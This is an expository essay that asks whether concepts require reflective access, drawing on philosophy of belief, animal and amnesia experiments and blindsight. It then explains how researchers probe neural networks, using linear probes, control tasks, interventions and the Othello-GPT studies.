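One of Stich's examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who made patterns of random black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid. When each eye sees an identical copy, the pattern looks flat. When the experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seems to float in front of the rest or behind it. Viewers believe that it looks nearer or farther, but they can't say why. Some state in them presumably represents how far the dots on one retina are shifted relative to those on the other. Stich also cites the stored information that lets a speaker judge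 at once that a new sentence is grammatical.

According to Stich, states such as the rules of grammar stored in your language system differ from beliefs in two ways. People have conscious access to their beliefs, so they can normally report them when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous": almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule of grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. Suppose also that your language system does store that rule. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although a linguist who *believed* that English had the rule would conclude it immediately.

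Gilbert Harman argued that even retinal stimulation is a belief, since perceivers infer distance from it and inference relates beliefs to one another. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference, but concludes that inference isn't confined to beliefs. Beliefs can enter many more inferences than the other states involved in perception. For example, the state that represents disparity leads to beliefs about apparent depth and to very little else.

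Stich's distinction is about beliefs, so it needs adapting to apply to concepts, which are parts of thoughts rather than whole ones. The natural adaptation is that a representation is a concept only if it can occur in states that are available to inference in general. By this standard, a person has the concept DOG only if thoughts containing it can combine in inference with their thoughts about leases, allergies and birthdays.

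Even ordinary beliefs meet the criterion of availability to inference imperfectly. The philosopher David Lewis once held three inconsistent beliefs: that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that philosophers overestimate the sophistication of verbal states and underestimate that of non-verbal ones, and that both meet such criteria imperfectly. Availability to inference therefore comes in degrees, so any border between concepts and other representations based on it will be blurred.

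### When access and inference come apart

Conscious access and availability to inference usually go together. Stich ends his paper by asking why, and he suspects that it is no accident but offers no explanation. The question matters for whether a non-reflective representation can ground a concept, because a state that its owner can't consciously access could still be a concept if availability to inference is enough, but not if conscious access is also required. As long as the two go together, we can't tell from ordinary human thought whether availability to inference is enough.

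Inaccessibility and inferential isolation begin to separate in Stich's third example. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, identical except that a retoucher had enlarged the pupils in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in that photograph but couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference. (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later collected many similar failures of self-explanation.) Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked about them, so the information was not inaccessible in the way disparity is. Yet it was isolated from their other beliefs. A man who also believed that the earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph wouldn't have concluded that several features were larger. Stich thinks this isolation explains our reluctance to say that he believed the pupils were larger. On Stich's account,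 a question about the pupils would give him a new belief instead of revealing an old one.

In a 2019 post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Declan Smithies uses two imaginary cases to separate the two marks completely. In both, someone represents a principle of grammar and believes that if the principle is true, Chomsky is mistaken.

- In the first case the person would judge that the principle is true if they considered it, but they don't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational. Since a state that commits someone to an inference is a belief, he concludes that the person believes the principle, even though the belief is isolated.
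- In the second case the person wouldn't judge that the principle is true, but the representation leads them to infer that Chomsky is mistaken anyway. Smithies finds this irrational too, because someone who wouldn't accept a premise ought, other things being equal, to refrain from drawing the conclusion. He decides that the representation is not a belief, however well connected it is.

If Smithies is right, access is what matters, but his verdict on the second case seems less secure than his verdict on the first. The person does look irrational from their own point of view, since they have reached a conclusion and can't find the premise. Yet the chess-playing children in Waights Hickman's example also act on rules they couldn't state, and their moves seem reasonable. The intuition that the person is irrational may depend on Smithies's choice of an adult who wouldn't accept the principle even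 after considering it explicitly.

The access that Smithies requires is also weaker than it first appears, because a belief that *p* must dispose its owner to judge that *p*, but not to judge anything about themselves. The person sorting photographs can judge "that's a dog", so their thought meets the requirement even though they can't inspect the state that does the sorting. The requirement excludes a speaker's stored grammar and the visual system's record of disparity, but not the concept DOG.

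Smithies also makes a claim about reflection, that a belief can justify other beliefs only if it also justifies its owner in believing that they have it. Otherwise someone could be justified in believing "it's raining, and I don't have justification to believe that it's raining", which he thinks is never possible. This may be a reasonable demand on adults who ask themselves what they are entitled to believe, but it implies that a toddler has justification for beliefs about her own mind that she can't yet form. The claim is also about which beliefs can justify others, so it sets a condition on having concepts only if a concept must figure in justified thought.

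### Noticing a mistake

The philosopher Colin Allen looked for a test that works without language. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he proposes that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X when it meets three conditions:

1. it systematically tells some Xs from some things that aren't Xs;
2. it can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so;
3. it can learn to tell them apart better as a result.

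Allen offers these as evidence that an animal has a concept, not as an account of what having one is. He compares them to a victim's blood on a suspect's socks, which is a good reason to suspect murder but not part of what murder is. He reasons that an animal can't discover a mistake just from how things look now, because appearances misled it in the first place. It needs some standing representation of Xs to compare the appearance with.

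Whether this involves reflective access depends on what "detecting a mistake" means. Suppose a dog charges at a dark shape under a hedge, finds a bin bag and walks off. Perhaps it took the shape for a cat and then saw a bag, without representing its own error. Or perhaps it registered that its first response was wrong, which would be a simple form of monitoring. Allen's third condition narrows the choice slightly, since the dog must also become harder to fool. But a system could achieve that by comparing what it expected with what it found and adjusting itself, without noticing the comparison.

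Pigeons show how much an animal can do when it meets only the first condition. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs that contained people. They used over 1,200 photographs, and the people in them were near or distant, clothed or naked, and sometimes half hidden. The birds learned to peck much more at pictures with people in them, including pictures they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorized the set.

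It is harder to say what the birds were sorting by. In a similar experiment in 1988, Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant found that capuchin monkeys tended to mistake pictures with reddish patches, such as one of a cut watermelon, for pictures of people. This is the problem of DOG and BARKER again, except that here the odd cases actually occurred. William Vaughan obtained a more impressive result the same year. He divided 40 photographs arbitrarily into two sets, rewarded pigeons for pecking at one set, and then kept switching which set earned food. After many switches, a bird needed to see only a few photographs before changing its response to the rest. It was treating the photographs in a set as belonging together, although they shared only their history. A single structure of the kind that Davies requires for tacit knowledge would explain this, whereas a separate habit for each picture would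 not.

None of these birds clearly met Allen's second condition, because they could tell from the food when they were wrong. Researchers have tried to test for monitoring more directly by letting animals decline a difficult trial. A dolphin, for example, learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It could also escape the trial with a third response, and did so mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its errors. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues list apes, capuchins, macaques, pigeons and rats among the other animals tested. They acknowledge that simple association could produce the same behaviour in some of these designs. Tones near the boundary have often gone unrewarded, so an animal might avoid them as it would any poor source of food, without registering its own uncertainty.

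### Judging how well a concept serves

Even if a dolphin did register uncertainty, it would be judging only a single tone. A thinker can also have a sense of whether a concept is good in general, and Shea (2019) suggests in *Concept-metacognition* that this is a neglected part of human thought. Someone who cracks a hazelnut learns how it tastes, stores this with HAZELNUT, and expects the next one to taste the same. HAZELNUT is a good concept for this purpose because such expectations usually come true, whereas PHYSICAL OBJECT would be a bad one because most physical objects don't taste like hazelnuts.

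Shea identifies three ways a person's concept can serve them badly. They may know little about the things it covers, as most people do about Higgs bosons. They may often misapply it. Or the category may support few predictions. Learning that someone is a motorist, for example, reveals less about them than learning that they are a priest. A thinker might track these problems separately or have only an overall sense that a concept is unreliable. That sense could be an explicit judgement, such as a psychologist's view that INNATENESS is too confused to use, or just a feeling that affects how much the person relies on a thought.

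The evidence for this is thin so far, as Shea says. In one kind of experiment, people study photographs from several unfamiliar families of birds and then predict, for each family, how accurately they will classify new examples. Their predictions are roughly reliable. But repetition can shift them, and seeing all the examples of one family together makes people more confident. The predictions may also reflect the recent study session rather than anything stored with the concept.

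Concept-metacognition involves monitoring by definition, so a theory that required it would require a form of reflective access. Shea doesn't propose such a theory. A person's confidence in a concept can rise and fall over the years, and psychologists could hardly study that change if each new level of confidence meant a different concept. He also allows that some young children may have concepts without any sense of how dependable those concepts are. Not every form of monitoring reaches awareness, either. When someone both feels and looks at an object, their brain weights touch and vision by how precise each one is, probably without their noticing. Shea notes that this process might simply combine two estimates of the object's size and not concern the brain's own states at all.

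### Sorting dots without remembering them

Patients with amnesia have seemed to separate skill at sorting more cleanly from awareness of what the skill relies on. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed patients and healthy people 40 patterns of dots, each made by scattering the dots of a single hidden prototype. The participants then judged which of 84 new patterns belonged with the ones they had studied, and the patients did about as well as the healthy group. In a separate test, participants studied five unrelated patterns eight times each and later tried to recognize them, and the patients did much worse. The contrast was starker in E.P., a profoundly amnesic patient who sorted as accurately as healthy people but whose recognition stayed at chance even after 40 presentations in a row.

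Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, found a similar pattern with a different task. Four cues predicted one of two outcomes with some probability, and participants learned from feedback. Amnesic patients improved from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as the other participants.

The first of two main objections is that the sorting test may teach the category. About half of the 84 test patterns are variations on the prototype and the other half are unrelated to one another, so anyone paying attention could notice that some of them look alike. Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery demonstrated this in 1999 by telling students that they had already seen some patterns, flashed too briefly to notice. The students had seen none, but they still sorted the test patterns well above chance. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*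 stresses how much the details of the sorting and recognition tests matter for this reason. Choi and Shin (2009), in a Korean study of dot patterns, ageing and dementia, matched the conditions of the two tests and still found that Alzheimer's patients had kept some of their ability to sort while losing much of their recognition. This answers the objection that the tests differed, but it doesn't rule out learning during the test.

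The second objection is that a single weakened memory system could explain both results. A new member of the category resembles all 40 studied patterns, so 40 faint memories can add up to a strong impression, whereas one of the five unrelated patterns matches only the memory of itself. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes a related proposal, that amnesia lowers the learning rate of a single system. Patients would then forget single events but could still build a skill over many trials. E.P. is harder to explain this way because he showed no recognition at all.

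The patients' success is also limited. *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* reports that amnesic patients sorted dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at learning to sort paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. According to *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* (2023), patients do well at separating members of one category from everything else but badly at telling two categories apart. They also fail with scenes, and pooling the studies reveals clear deficits.

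Recognition tests measure whether someone remembers an earlier event, which isn't the same as reflective access to a representation they have now. A patient could forget every studied pattern and still be fully aware that the one on the screen looks like a member of the category. At most, the experiments show that a person can learn a category without remembering how, as is true of nearly everyone who has the concept DOG.

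### Guesses that turn out right

In other experiments, researchers ask people about their present knowledge. In 1967 Arthur Reber had participants memorize strings of letters that followed rules about which letter could follow which. He then told them that there had been rules, without saying what they were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They were right about 79% of the time but couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules implicitly. Amnesic patients can do the task too.

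Critics replied that Reber had asked about the wrong thing. Don Dulany and colleagues had participants mark the letters that made each string seem right or wrong, and the marks accounted for their judgements. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only the permitted pairs of letters could also judge new strings well above chance. Someone who knows that X often follows T, and can say so, may therefore do well on the test while being aware of the knowledge they are using, even if they don't know the grammar Reber asked about.

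Tests of awareness can also be too weak to detect it. In 2016 Miguel Vadillo and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of another supposedly unconscious skill, in which people find a target faster when the layout of a display repeats. Individual studies often found no significant sign that participants recognized the layouts. The pooled results showed a modest but clear effect, which many of the experiments had apparently been too small to detect.

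Blindsight is the most famous case of sensitivity without awareness. Surgeons had removed part of the visual cortex of a patient known as D.B., which left him blind in part of his visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues showed that he could still point to lights there and tell an X from an O, though he said he was guessing.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that such patients have severely degraded conscious vision and are cautious about calling it seeing. Detection statistics show how this caution could mislead. Suppose a light raises the average level of an internal signal from 0 to 1, and the signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 with or without the light. If patients say "I saw it" only when the signal exceeds 2.5, they will report about 7 lights in every 100. If they instead have to choose which of two moments contained the light, and they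 pick the one with the stronger signal, they will be right 76% of the time. The same faint signal produces both results, so a patient who denies seeing the light and then guesses well need not have two kinds of vision.

Caution may not explain everything. In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested a patient known as G.Y., using measures that separate sensitivity from caution. He was still better at picking which of two moments contained a target than his yes-or-no answers predicted, whereas people with normal vision showed no such gap when looking at very faint targets. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau have also disputed Phillips's use of detection theory, and the debate remains open.

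Even if blindsight is unconscious, it isn't the example a defender of non-reflective concepts needs. Patients rarely act on what is in the blind field until someone asks them to guess, so the information is both inaccessible and largely isolated from inference. Once patients learn that their guesses are reliable, they can reason from them. But Smithies argues that they then reason from two ordinary beliefs, "I'm inclined to guess that there's an X" and "my guesses are usually right", and that the unconscious perception justifies nothing. Jonathan Najenson, in a comment on Smithies's post, objects that the perception could count as evidence once the patient has learned to trust it. Ned Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who no longer needs prompting and simply finds themselves knowing what is there. This case would come closer to inference without conscious vision, but the superblindsighter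 could report the resulting thoughts like anyone else.

### Bees, and two kinds of concept

Byrne would regard most of these tests as too strict. His argument for concepts in simple animals has four steps:

1. Bees perceive, and perception gives them knowledge of their surroundings. They can learn their way through mazes and tell two objects from three.
2. Whoever knows something believes it.
3. Whoever believes something about Xs as such has the concept X.
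4. So bees have concepts.

Byrne argues that being isolated does not stop bees' perceptual states from being beliefs, because some human beliefs are isolated too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Byrne suggests that this person believes both that the lines are unequal and that they are equal, but has learned not to act on the first belief. An animal without that ability would believe whatever it perceived.

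On this view, not every internal state is a concept. The child perceives that one toy is nearer, so she gets no belief about retinal disparity. Byrne also sees no need to credit a single-celled paramecium with perception, since it only registers what touches it. The weakest step is the third, when it is applied to bees. A bee that flies to the panel with three dots may be responding to their number or to the amount of edge in the pattern. To know that it has the concept THREE, one must show that it believes something about three things *as three*, usually through tests of sorting and recombination. Those tests are still needed on Byrne's view, even though it doesn't require reflective access.

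*Two Kinds of Concept* accepts that animals have concepts and argues that people also have a second kind. Piccinini points to cases where people have a skill but can't describe it, or can describe it but don't have it. Touch typists generally can't say where the keys are, for instance, and people can describe how to play tennis without being able to play it. He also cites a study in which speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish named 60 containers and then grouped them by similarity. The speakers grouped the containers in much the same way, even though their names divided them in conflicting ways. Piccinini infers that an implicit concept guides the grouping and an explicit concept, subject to the conventions of a language, guides the naming. Explicit concepts also let people form definitions, such as "mother of a parent" for GRANDMOTHER, and think about what is absent, possible or imaginary.

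The containers don't quite prove this, because English and Spanish speakers could have the same concepts and differ only in which words they attach to them. But the division between implicit and explicit concepts helps make sense of the experiments. Piccinini assigns sorting and simple expectation to implicit concepts, and these are the abilities that pigeons and amnesic patients display. He assigns wide recombination and general inference, among other abilities, to explicit concepts, and he identifies explicit processes by whether people can report their contents. His two kinds of concept therefore reproduce the pattern that puzzled Stich, since inference and access both still belong to the explicit kind.

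The table sets the conditions against the cases. "Not shown" means that the experiments described here don't settle the matter.

| | Use without the stimulus | Recombination | General inference | Detecting one's own errors | Sense of how well it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the condition require reflective access?* | No | No | Disputed | Monitoring, at most | Monitoring |
| Retinal disparity | No | Only with positions in view | No | No | No |
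| Pigeons sorting photographs of people | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; food corrects them | Not shown |
| Amnesic patients sorting dots | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Blindsight | No | Not shown | Only through beliefs about guessing | Not shown | Learned from others or from results |
| An adult thinking about dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes, imperfectly | Yes | Probably |

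## What probing a neural network shows

Researchers have to use behaviour, brain damage or rough measurements of brain activity to infer how a person's brain distinguishes dogs from other things. With a neural network, they can record the internal state directly and train a probe to read a property off it. A probe's accuracy alone supports a much weaker claim than that the network has the concept.

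### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a network carries information about dogs. The simplest kind of probe takes four steps.

1. Show the network a few thousand pictures and record the layer's activation h for each one, with the label 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. The network itself stays fixed from here on.
2. Give the probe a list of weights w, as long as h, and a single number b. For each picture the probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The product w·h is a score along a direction, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the picture shows a dog.
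3. Adjust w and b to make the total error as small as possible. A dog adds −log p to the error and any other animal adds −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes cost the most.
4. Test the probe on pictures that played no part in the training.

In the invented three-number layer where the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) separated the dogs, training a probe might give w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −2.5. The poodle and the husky both score 5, so p = σ(5 − 2.5) ≈ 0.92. The cat and the horse score 0, so p = σ(0 − 2.5) ≈ 0.08.

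Researchers favour linear probes because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives. If a weighted sum can pick out the dogs, a later layer could do it too. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a network can contain information that linear probes can't decode, and describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

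### What to compare the accuracy with

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose it reads a language model's activations and predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. If "walk" was a verb throughout the training text, the probe can learn to identify the word "walk" and predict "verb", even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that the experimenter gives every distinct word a random part of speech and relabels the whole text to match. "Walk" might become a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The figures below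 are invented.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 71% | 25 points |
| Large nonlinear | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but we learn less about the network from it because it could have done almost as well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that, for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as other researchers had.

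Control tasks wrongly assume that the activations don't help a probe predict random labels. If an activation identifies the word "walk", a probe can easily look up any label attached to "walk", so its control score partly reflects what the network encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48% of the random labels right, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By the standard measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

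The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state, transplanted from a model's step-by-step reasoning, would let the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

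*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That seems too generous, because the input may give the property away before the network has done any work. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this by placing each probe score between a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

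U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the language model Llama-2 represents where named places are. Garg trained a predictor on only short runs of letters in the names. For places around the world, it explained 61% of the variation in their coordinates, while the probe on the largest model explained 91%. With the ceiling set at 100%, U = (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77, so most of what spelling leaves unexplained is available in the activations. For places in New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number, spelling explained 33% and the probe on the same model explained 36%. That difference is too small to show that the model has a map of the city.

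### Presence, use and content

People draw three different conclusions from a successful probe for dogs:

- *Presence*: the activations contain information about whether the picture shows a dog.
- *Use*: the network relies on that information to produce its output.
- *Content*: the network represents the animal as a dog, and not as a barker or a furry thing.

Accuracy on new pictures, together with a suitable control and floor, is good evidence of presence. To show use, a researcher has to interfere with the network. One method is to erase the probed direction. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the erased activation is

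h′ = h − (h·u)u.

For the poodle this gives (3, 4, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 1). The cat already scored 0, so its activation doesn't change. After erasure every picture scores 0, and the researcher runs the later layers on the altered activations. If the network now confuses dogs with cats, and erasing a random direction does less damage, it was relying on the erased direction. If it still sorts them correctly, either it never used that direction or it had the same information elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models in 2021, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts.

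Shifting an activation along the direction is more informative than erasing the direction, because the researcher can predict a particular change and not just a loss of accuracy. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the cat's activation gives (7, 1, 2), which scores 5, like a dog. If the network then calls the cat a dog and still gets its colour right, it plausibly uses the direction to tell cats from dogs, as the probe suggested.

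These tests matter because a model's activations often contain information that the model doesn't use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a category to the broader one above it. Probing recovered the link in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, altering the directions gave little control over which word came next. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that models' activations revealed geometric constraints in technical drawings that the models did not act on. In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for whether statements are true, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features. The features that aligned best with the probe weren't necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers. So even a researcher who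 knows a probe's weights exactly has to intervene to find out what the model uses.

Establishing what a representation is about is harder than establishing whether the network uses it. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface, and correlation alone doesn't show which of these the cell represents. Similarly, when dogs regularly appear with something else, a probe for dogs doesn't show which of the two the network represents.

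### The Othello experiments

The best-known attempt to show more than the presence of information in a network began in 2022 with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

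Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue 20 million randomly generated Othello games, written as lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The model was never shown the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It hadn't just memorised the games, since a version trained without any game that opened on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

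The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% error on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error stayed above 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

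To test whether the model used its representation of the board, the researchers adjusted its activations mid-game until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that were legal on the altered board, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions. Measured against the altered board, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. When they repeated the test on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain that result, because those positions had never come up in a game.

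A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network using the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". "Mine" means belonging to whoever moves next. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

Algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe for "black" would need numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the two equal cases gives 2c > 0, and adding the two unequal cases gives 2c < 0, so no such numbers exist. Every linear probe for a disc's colour can therefore fail even when the network linearly encodes whose disc it is.

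With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change how the model represented a square by adding a single direction to the activations, and flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels worked even on a one-layer model. Garg's floor is the accuracy of a predictor that knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips, which gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scores only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 99%, recovering 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

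The two studies probed the same network and differed only in the labels they used. If Nanda and colleagues hadn't tried new labels, researchers might still believe that the model encodes the board in a complicated nonlinear way. A probe can only test for the labels that researchers choose, so a poor score may reflect a poor choice of labels.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. But altering the represented board late in the game still changed the model's predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so it probably uses both the board and some shortcut to predict moves.

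Othello-GPT is an unusually clear case of non-reflective representation. Its states carry information about the board, guide its predictions and can be wrong, but it can't report any of this because its entire vocabulary is 60 squares. It is less clear whether it has the concept MINE. Its "mine" direction combines with every square on the board, including in positions that could never arise, but there is no sign that it combines with anything else. In that respect it resembles the visual system's record of retinal disparity more than an adult's concept DOG. The interventions also don't settle what the direction represents. "Belongs to the player about to move" and "is the colour of the next disc" fit exactly the same discs, so altering the direction changes both at once.

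### Concepts from descriptions

Unlike Othello-GPT, which plays one game, large language models deal with nearly every subject people write about. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave such models a reverse-dictionary task. Each prompt pairs a few descriptions with the right words, then gives a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model has to supply the word "moon". The researchers treated the state the model forms on reading the new description as its representation of the concept.

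The language model LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. It wasn't just copying from the prompt. In one test, the prompt paired the description being tested with a meaningless symbol. With no other examples, the model repeated the symbol, but as correct examples about other concepts were added, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

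Xu and colleagues then measured how similar the model's states for different concepts were. The pattern of similarities became more stable with more examples. Its correlation with the pattern from 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. The pattern also matched human judgements fairly well. Sorting things by similarity into categories such as food and animals was correct 90.6% of the time. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a limit of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

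This is strong evidence that models contain information about how concepts relate to each other, but the evidence that they use it is weaker. Across dozens of models, those whose similarities most resembled LLaMA3-70B's also did better on a range of reasoning and language tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models trained on more text tend to be better at most things, so size and training data could explain both results. Xu and colleagues concede that models may not draw on these representations when they generate text ordinarily.

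### Who did what to whom

If a network's states for concepts simply added together, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same, since the order of a sum makes no difference. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that networks solve this by pairing each item, or *filler*, with a *role* such as subject or object. In a toy version, let cats be 2 and dogs be 3, and let the subject fill the first place in a list and the object the second. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 3) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 2). In the full version, fillers and roles are both vectors, and the encoding of a whole structure is

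W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the table made by multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector. W and b stretch, turn and shift the sum of these tables, so reading the raw numbers doesn't reveal the pattern.

The team's test is more demanding than an ordinary probe. They fit the equation to a network's internal vectors, remove the part of the network that produced those vectors, and feed the equation's output into what remains. They tried this on networks trained to reverse lists of letters, using 21 roles that counted each letter's position from both ends. The patched network reversed at least 99.98% of new lists correctly in each of ten runs. It failed when the equation gave all letters the same role. A scheme with 729 possible roles also did worse than the one with 21, so the success wasn't just due to having more numbers to adjust.

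McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven large language models, and they could edit it. When they gave a model "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and altered its state to move "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". An equation fitted to sentences where "scientist" was never the subject also predicted the model's states for sentences where it was.

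That last result bears on Evans's generality constraint, which requires a thinker who can combine a concept with some others to be able to combine it with the rest. The equation would not have fit a model that stored "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated items. The model seems instead to build both from the same part, much as Davies's machine with shared components does, and without any sign that this requires reflective access. However, the experimenters chose which roles to look for, and they point out that a successful equation captures everything in the network's states but may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. For instance, an equation that counts positions from both ends will fit a network that counts only from the left. So, as with the Othello labels, a good fit doesn't show that the network makes the same distinctions as the experimenter.

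### Triangles again

A probe is a sorting test that a researcher applies to a network's activations instead of its behaviour, so Fodor's objection to sorting tests applies to it too. Suppose one researcher labels a thousand figures "triangle" or "not a triangle", and another labels the same figures "trilateral" or "not a trilateral". Their labels will all match, and since training uses only the activations and labels, both researchers will get the same w and b. Because the two probes are identical, no control task can distinguish them, and erasing the direction will affect both in the same way.

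More data helps distinguish two labels for a probe only if some examples fit one label but not the other. Dogs that can't bark would distinguish a probe for DOG from one for BARKER, and a change of turn distinguished "black" from "mine". Data can't do this for TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL, because every figure that fits one fits the other. Covering a figure's corners would show only what evidence the network uses, as it does with people.

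### Whether structure narrows the choice

One could also examine how the single direction relates to the network's other states. On a structural account of representation, a set of internal states represents a set of things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such mirroring is easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids.

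Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions. Later processing must respond to the relations among the states, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the things in question. There is some evidence that language models meet the condition about processing. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answers "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital by adding a certain vector to its state, and that adding the same vector to its state for China yields "Beijing". (In 37% of cases the transplanted vector had no effect.)

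The condition about success is harder to check, because facts about the world affect how people write. A model's states for "violet" and "turquoise" might match the colours themselves, or only the way the words are used in text. Williams proposes an experiment for cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. A researcher could adjust a layer to match the true capitals more closely, then adjust it to match the word pairings instead, and see which change improves the model's performance more. What counts as improvement depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives the most likely next word, even if the resulting statement is false. If people have also rewarded the model for honest and helpful answers, it succeeds when it gets the facts right.

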